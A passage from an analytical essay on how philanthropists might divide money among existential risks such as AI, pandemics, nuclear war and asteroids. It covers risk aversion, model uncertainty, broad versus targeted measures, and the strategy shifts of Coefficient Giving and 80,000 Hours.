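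Caution has some effect when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose there is a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, worth −1, a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, and an 85% chance of a good future, worth 1. To a risk-neutral person, turning a one-point chance of tyranny into a one-point chance of a good future is worth twice as much as doing the same for extinction. To someone who uses r(S) = S², it is worth 2.1 times as much. Buchak suggests that it is close to the limit of reasonable caution to care five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half. Raising S to the power of 2.6 gives roughly that attitude, and the figure is then 2.2. Here caution slightly favours work against tyranny, but gives no reason to divide a budget. (If some futures were bad enough, it could even make extinction look preferable, as Pettigrew found.)

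It is also doubtful that people should be cautious on behalf of future generations at all. Buchak argues that we don't know how future people feel about risk and should not impose gambles on them. Mogensen replies that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out each person's prospects separately and then combining them. He argues that no known way of doing this gives acceptable results when the decision also affects who will exist, as decisions about extinction always do. Snowden argues that people choosing for others should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare.

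### Not knowing which risk comes first

A funder may want to spread money simply because the ranking could be wrong. Suppose there are two theories. If the first is true, spending the whole budget on risk 1 removes three basis points of risk, and spending it on risk 2 removes one. If the second is true, the figures are reversed. An even split removes two basis points either way.

A funder who gives the first theory a 60% chance expects to remove 2.2 basis points by spending everything on risk 1, 1.8 by spending everything on risk 2, and 2 by splitting, so spending everything on risk 1 is best. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* makes the general point that, with constant returns, someone who can put probabilities on the possibilities should fund only the cause with the highest expected value, however unsure they are about it.

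*Even Allocation Strategy under High Model Ambiguity* recommends something close to an even split when a donor is very undecided and has little idea which model is right. One way to defend this is to judge each plan by the theory least favourable to it. Either way of concentrating the money then scores 1, and the split scores 2. But this rule ignores how likely each theory is. Someone 99% confident in the first theory would still split the money and give up a third of the expected reduction. The rule is hard to defend unless the donor can't say which theory is more likely.

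Uncertainty about which of two risks ranks higher matters more for a large funder. It brings the expected values of reducing each risk closer together, so with diminishing returns, the lower-ranked risk becomes worth funding sooner.

### Spending to learn

Suppose a foundation has $10 million a year for ten years. Each million removes two units of risk if spent on risk 1. On risk 2, there is a 20% chance that each million removes five units and an 80% chance that it removes only one, which makes 1.8 on average. Spending everything on risk 1 removes 200 units. If a year of funding risk 2 would reveal which figure is right, the foundation can try it and then choose the better risk for the other nine years. The expected result is

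18 + 0.2 × 450 + 0.8 × 180 = 252 units.

So a year spent on the apparently worse risk raises the total by about a quarter. With only two years of funding left, this experiment would raise the total from 40 units to 44, and with one year left it would lower the total from 20 to 18. Funders who expect advanced AI very soon therefore have less reason to experiment.

The harder condition to meet is that the trial reveals the answer. Berger (2014) warns in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* that a philanthropist would struggle to know whether they were making a difference to risks this rare. A year of grants can show whether a field has good teams and how much more money they could use, but it can't show how far the probability of extinction fell. Such learning has still changed plans. According to Good Ventures, Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of Open Philanthropy, changed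 his mind about three important issues, which greatly affected how promising he found some causes. A small donor doesn't need to spread money across causes to get this benefit, because large funders publish much of what they learn.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, divides its money between worldviews, its term for sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how to bring about change. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four: one centred on global health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophic risk, one on scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals.

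Open Philanthropy argued for this approach in a 2016 essay, for cases where several worldviews are highly plausible and putting all the money behind any one of them would bring strongly diminishing returns. If the worldviews share a common scale of value, this is the same calculation as for the foundation with $250 million. The newer argument is that there may be no common scale. Someone who counts animal suffering equally with human suffering and someone who doesn't may disagree about what kind of thing matters, not only how much it matters. Coefficient Giving therefore gives each worldview money according to how credible it seems overall. It accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard, and that the philosophical claim about scales is controversial.

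Even if the claim is right, it does little to settle the choice among existential risks. AI, pandemics and nuclear war all belong to the worldview concerned with global catastrophic risk, so the argument supports funding malaria nets alongside AI safety, but not pandemic prevention alongside AI safety. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* reports that the organisation made this gift, for global health, in July 2026. The argument can apply among existential risks when moral views rank them differently. Someone who counts only people alive today can accept the superforecasters' estimates and rank nuclear war above AI, so a funder who gives real weight both to that view and to one that also counts future generations might support work on both risks.

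Coefficient Giving recommends this division for very large sums. It says smaller donors, and people more convinced of one worldview, can reasonably focus on a single area.

### Measures that work against many risks

A funder can also spread protection without dividing the budget, by paying for something that helps against several risks at once. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. Let c be the probability that a threat gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience. The probability of extinction is

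p = c × g × e.

If c is 20%, g is 10% and e is 1%, then p is 0.02%. Halving any of the three halves p, even though it lowers c by ten percentage points and e by only half a point. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise asking which probability can be halved the most times, instead of which can be lowered by the most points. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because little could keep the damage from becoming global after an impact, so money should go to finding and deflecting asteroids beforehand and to securing food supplies for afterwards. A big enough budget should cover all three layers, since returns diminish within each, but a small one may run out before it is worth moving to a second layer.

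Prevention is often specific to one threat. Telescopes that track asteroids, for example, do not protect against viruses. Resilience is usually broader, and a self-sufficient shelter could protect people both from a plague carried by other people and from a climate in which crops fail. It would be less useful against what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an agency risk, in which someone or something, such as a hostile AI system, is deliberately trying to reach every survivor and can plan for the shelters. Extra shelters may also add little to the protection that existing shelters, isolated communities and submarine crews already provide.

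How large an advantage breadth gives depends on how the risks compare. Let P_b be the combined probability of all the catastrophes that a broad measure works against, and P_t the probability of the one that a targeted programme works against. If a given sum removes a share s_b of the first or s_t of the second, then for small risks the broad measure is better when

s_b ÷ s_t > P_t ÷ P_b.

A measure that covers many small risks gains little from its breadth when one or two risks make up most of the total. Stores of food and equipment, for example, would help against pathogens, nuclear war and natural hazards, but not against AI. On Ord's figures, those risks add up to about 3.4%, compared with 10% for AI, so to match AI safety work for the same money, the stores would have to remove about three times as large a share of the risk they cover. Targeted biosecurity covers almost as much risk as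 the stores do, because engineered pathogens alone account for 3.3%. On the superforecasters' figures, the stores cover about 0.09% and would have to remove four times the share that AI work does.

Unforeseen threats are a better reason for broad measures. Ord's total is about three percentage points above the sum of the named risks in the earlier table, partly because it includes dangers nobody has thought of. Nobody can design a programme specifically for those. If the stores worked against all of this extra risk, they would cover twice as much risk as before.

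Better collective decision-making might reduce every existential risk, including the risk from AI. A measure that reduced all of Ord's 16.7% evenly would match AI safety work if its percentage reduction were only 60% as large as the one AI safety work achieves in AI risk. Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, compare collective intelligence to a tightrope walker's pole, which helps against both a gust of wind and a stumble. They review experiments in which some small groups outperformed others across many kinds of task, with a single factor explaining 43% of the variation. How members interacted mattered more than their individual skill. In another experiment, a prediction market forecast the spread of disease better than extrapolation from past trends did. These results are encouraging, but a government in a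 crisis is very different from a small group in a laboratory, and nobody knows what share of existential risk better collective decision-making could remove.

Broad measures can also conflict. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which places could best withstand nuclear war, eruptions, pandemics and other disasters, finds that nowhere is resilient against all of them. Isolation, self-sufficient food production, good government and decentralisation help most often, but many of these qualities are in tension. Australia does well across the widest range of disasters, but it would still need international trade. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the smaller example of travel restrictions, which might slow a pandemic but also slow research on a treatment.

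### How Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas

Open Philanthropy publicly compared catastrophic risks before choosing which ones to fund work on. It was then a project within GiveWell, funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Berger judged the risks by importance, tractability and "crowdedness", the reverse of neglectedness. As a group, they looked important and uncrowded but hard to reduce.

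Most natural risks dropped out because they were too unlikely or because nothing could be done about them. An eruption large enough to cause major crop failures had less than a 1% chance of happening in the next century, and nobody could prevent it. Antibiotic resistance was a serious health problem but unlikely to threaten civilisation, which had managed without antibiotics until about 1940. Of the human-made risks, climate change already received hundreds of millions of dollars a year from American philanthropists, and nuclear security received tens of millions. Berger knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions.

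That left three leading candidates. Berger put biosecurity first, then research on solar geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and how to govern it, then AI. He was inclined to defer to most AI researchers, who did not seem worried about powerful autonomous systems, and he guessed that AI would receive less money than the other two. Karnofsky disagreed in an added note, because he thought the stakes were large enough to justify work on AI even if that work had a fairly low chance of making a difference.

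By early 2015, a conference and an open letter had persuaded Open Philanthropy that many experts saw risks from AI worth preparing for. Elon Musk had just promised $10 million for research on those risks, so it was unclear how crowded the field would become. Open Philanthropy kept biosecurity first, partly because biosecurity was complicated enough to need a full-time specialist. Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) lists biosecurity and AI as the two focus areas it had by March of that year.

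Karnofsky's note comes close to using the general argument to choose a cause. Berger did something similar in an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, when he looked back on the decision and described AI as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". That would be an equally good reason to work on asteroids. Open Philanthropy's reasons for treating the two differently do not follow from the size of the future. It passed over asteroids because it thought a large impact very unlikely and the work comparatively crowded, and it took up AI because it suspected that people were neglecting useful preparations.

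The judgement about crowding also depended on whose money Open Philanthropy counted. The American government spent about $5 billion on biosecurity in 2012, but foundations spent very little, and Berger treated the field as uncrowded. He reasoned that a foundation might influence how a much larger government budget was spent. Someone who counted all spending equally would have found biosecurity much more crowded than AI.

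The amounts have since changed enormously. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and building the field | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |

Berger expected AI to receive less funding than biosecurity, but it received more than five times as much in both 2024 and 2025. This illustrates why a funder might keep several options open. Coefficient Giving has concentrated heavily on AI without giving up biosecurity, as one would expect if returns diminish. But it may not have arrived at this ratio by equalising returns, since it says staff time is the main limit on its impact.

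It gives two main reasons for growing so quickly. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and a wave of new donations may be coming, which organisations that grow now will be able to use well. One of its AI teams plans specifically for short timelines, while the others hedge across several. Growth on this scale weakens the original claim of neglect, unless the danger has also grown or the opportunities have improved.

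### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, but still wrote about many others. In 2025 it decided to put its new effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) explains that AGI might arrive much sooner than most staff at 80,000 Hours would have predicted five years earlier, that fairly few people were working on the dangers, and that there was a chance to influence events before laws and norms were settled. The organization also had too few researchers and writers to cover AI well while continuing everything else. It kept its older articles online, but would do little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI.

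These reasons go beyond the general argument because they concern timing, neglectedness, how much people can still change, and what one organisation can do. A small organisation may do better work by specialising even if the world as a whole should spread its efforts.

When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced the change on the EA Forum, a reader, Rocky, objected that a general careers service with thirteen years of experience would be hard to replace. Rocky argued that if transformative AI was only five years away, the world needed experts on nuclear war and pandemics to do their best work immediately, whether or not they believed the forecasts. Rocky wanted 80,000 Hours to start a separate organisation for AI and keep the general service.

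A member of 80,000 Hours' staff agreed that nuclear and biological work was still very important, and said the new strategy included it where it would help the world get through the arrival of AI. The strategy judged work by how much it would help AI go better, not by how closely it was related to AI. A separate website remained possible, but 80,000 Hours had to allocate its existing staff and website, and it thought their next efforts would do the most good on AI. This is a fair answer about the organisation's own time, but it doesn't fully meet the objection. 80,000 Hours influences so many careers that its advice can change the returns in a whole field, much as a large funder's money can. If too many of its readers leave biosecurity for AI, the next biosecurity researcher becomes more valuable than the next AI researcher.

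80,000 Hours partly allows for this. It says that most of the very best opportunities now involve AI, but that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on it, because personal situation and fit matter. It also acknowledges that its withdrawal from other areas makes them more neglected, and suggests that someone could start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security. Someone who already works in either field and is unusually well suited to it could therefore accept everything 80,000 Hours believes about AI and still reasonably stay.

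80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* calls the focus on AI "a significant bet", because AI progress might stall or its dangers might turn out smaller than expected. The update placed the use of AI by small groups to seize power near the top of the list. It also moved nuclear weapons under great power conflict, on the grounds that they are a major part of what makes such wars dangerous.

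Forecasts of when AGI will arrive have already moved in both directions. Until January 2026, 80,000 Hours described AGI "by 2030" as plausible. It then changed this to "within the next decade" because it had come to think that AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives neither period more than a 50% chance. By November, the AI Futures Project's forecasts had moved sharply earlier, with superhuman AI researchers probably arriving in 2027.

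If advanced AI arrives later, 80,000 Hours' change of strategy is less urgent, and nuclear and biological work has more time to matter. The case for advising people on AI careers is also stronger, because students would have time to train. If the AI Futures Project is right about an earlier date, 80,000 Hours was right to hurry, but much of its advice to students will come too late, and it would do more good by helping experienced people change jobs now.
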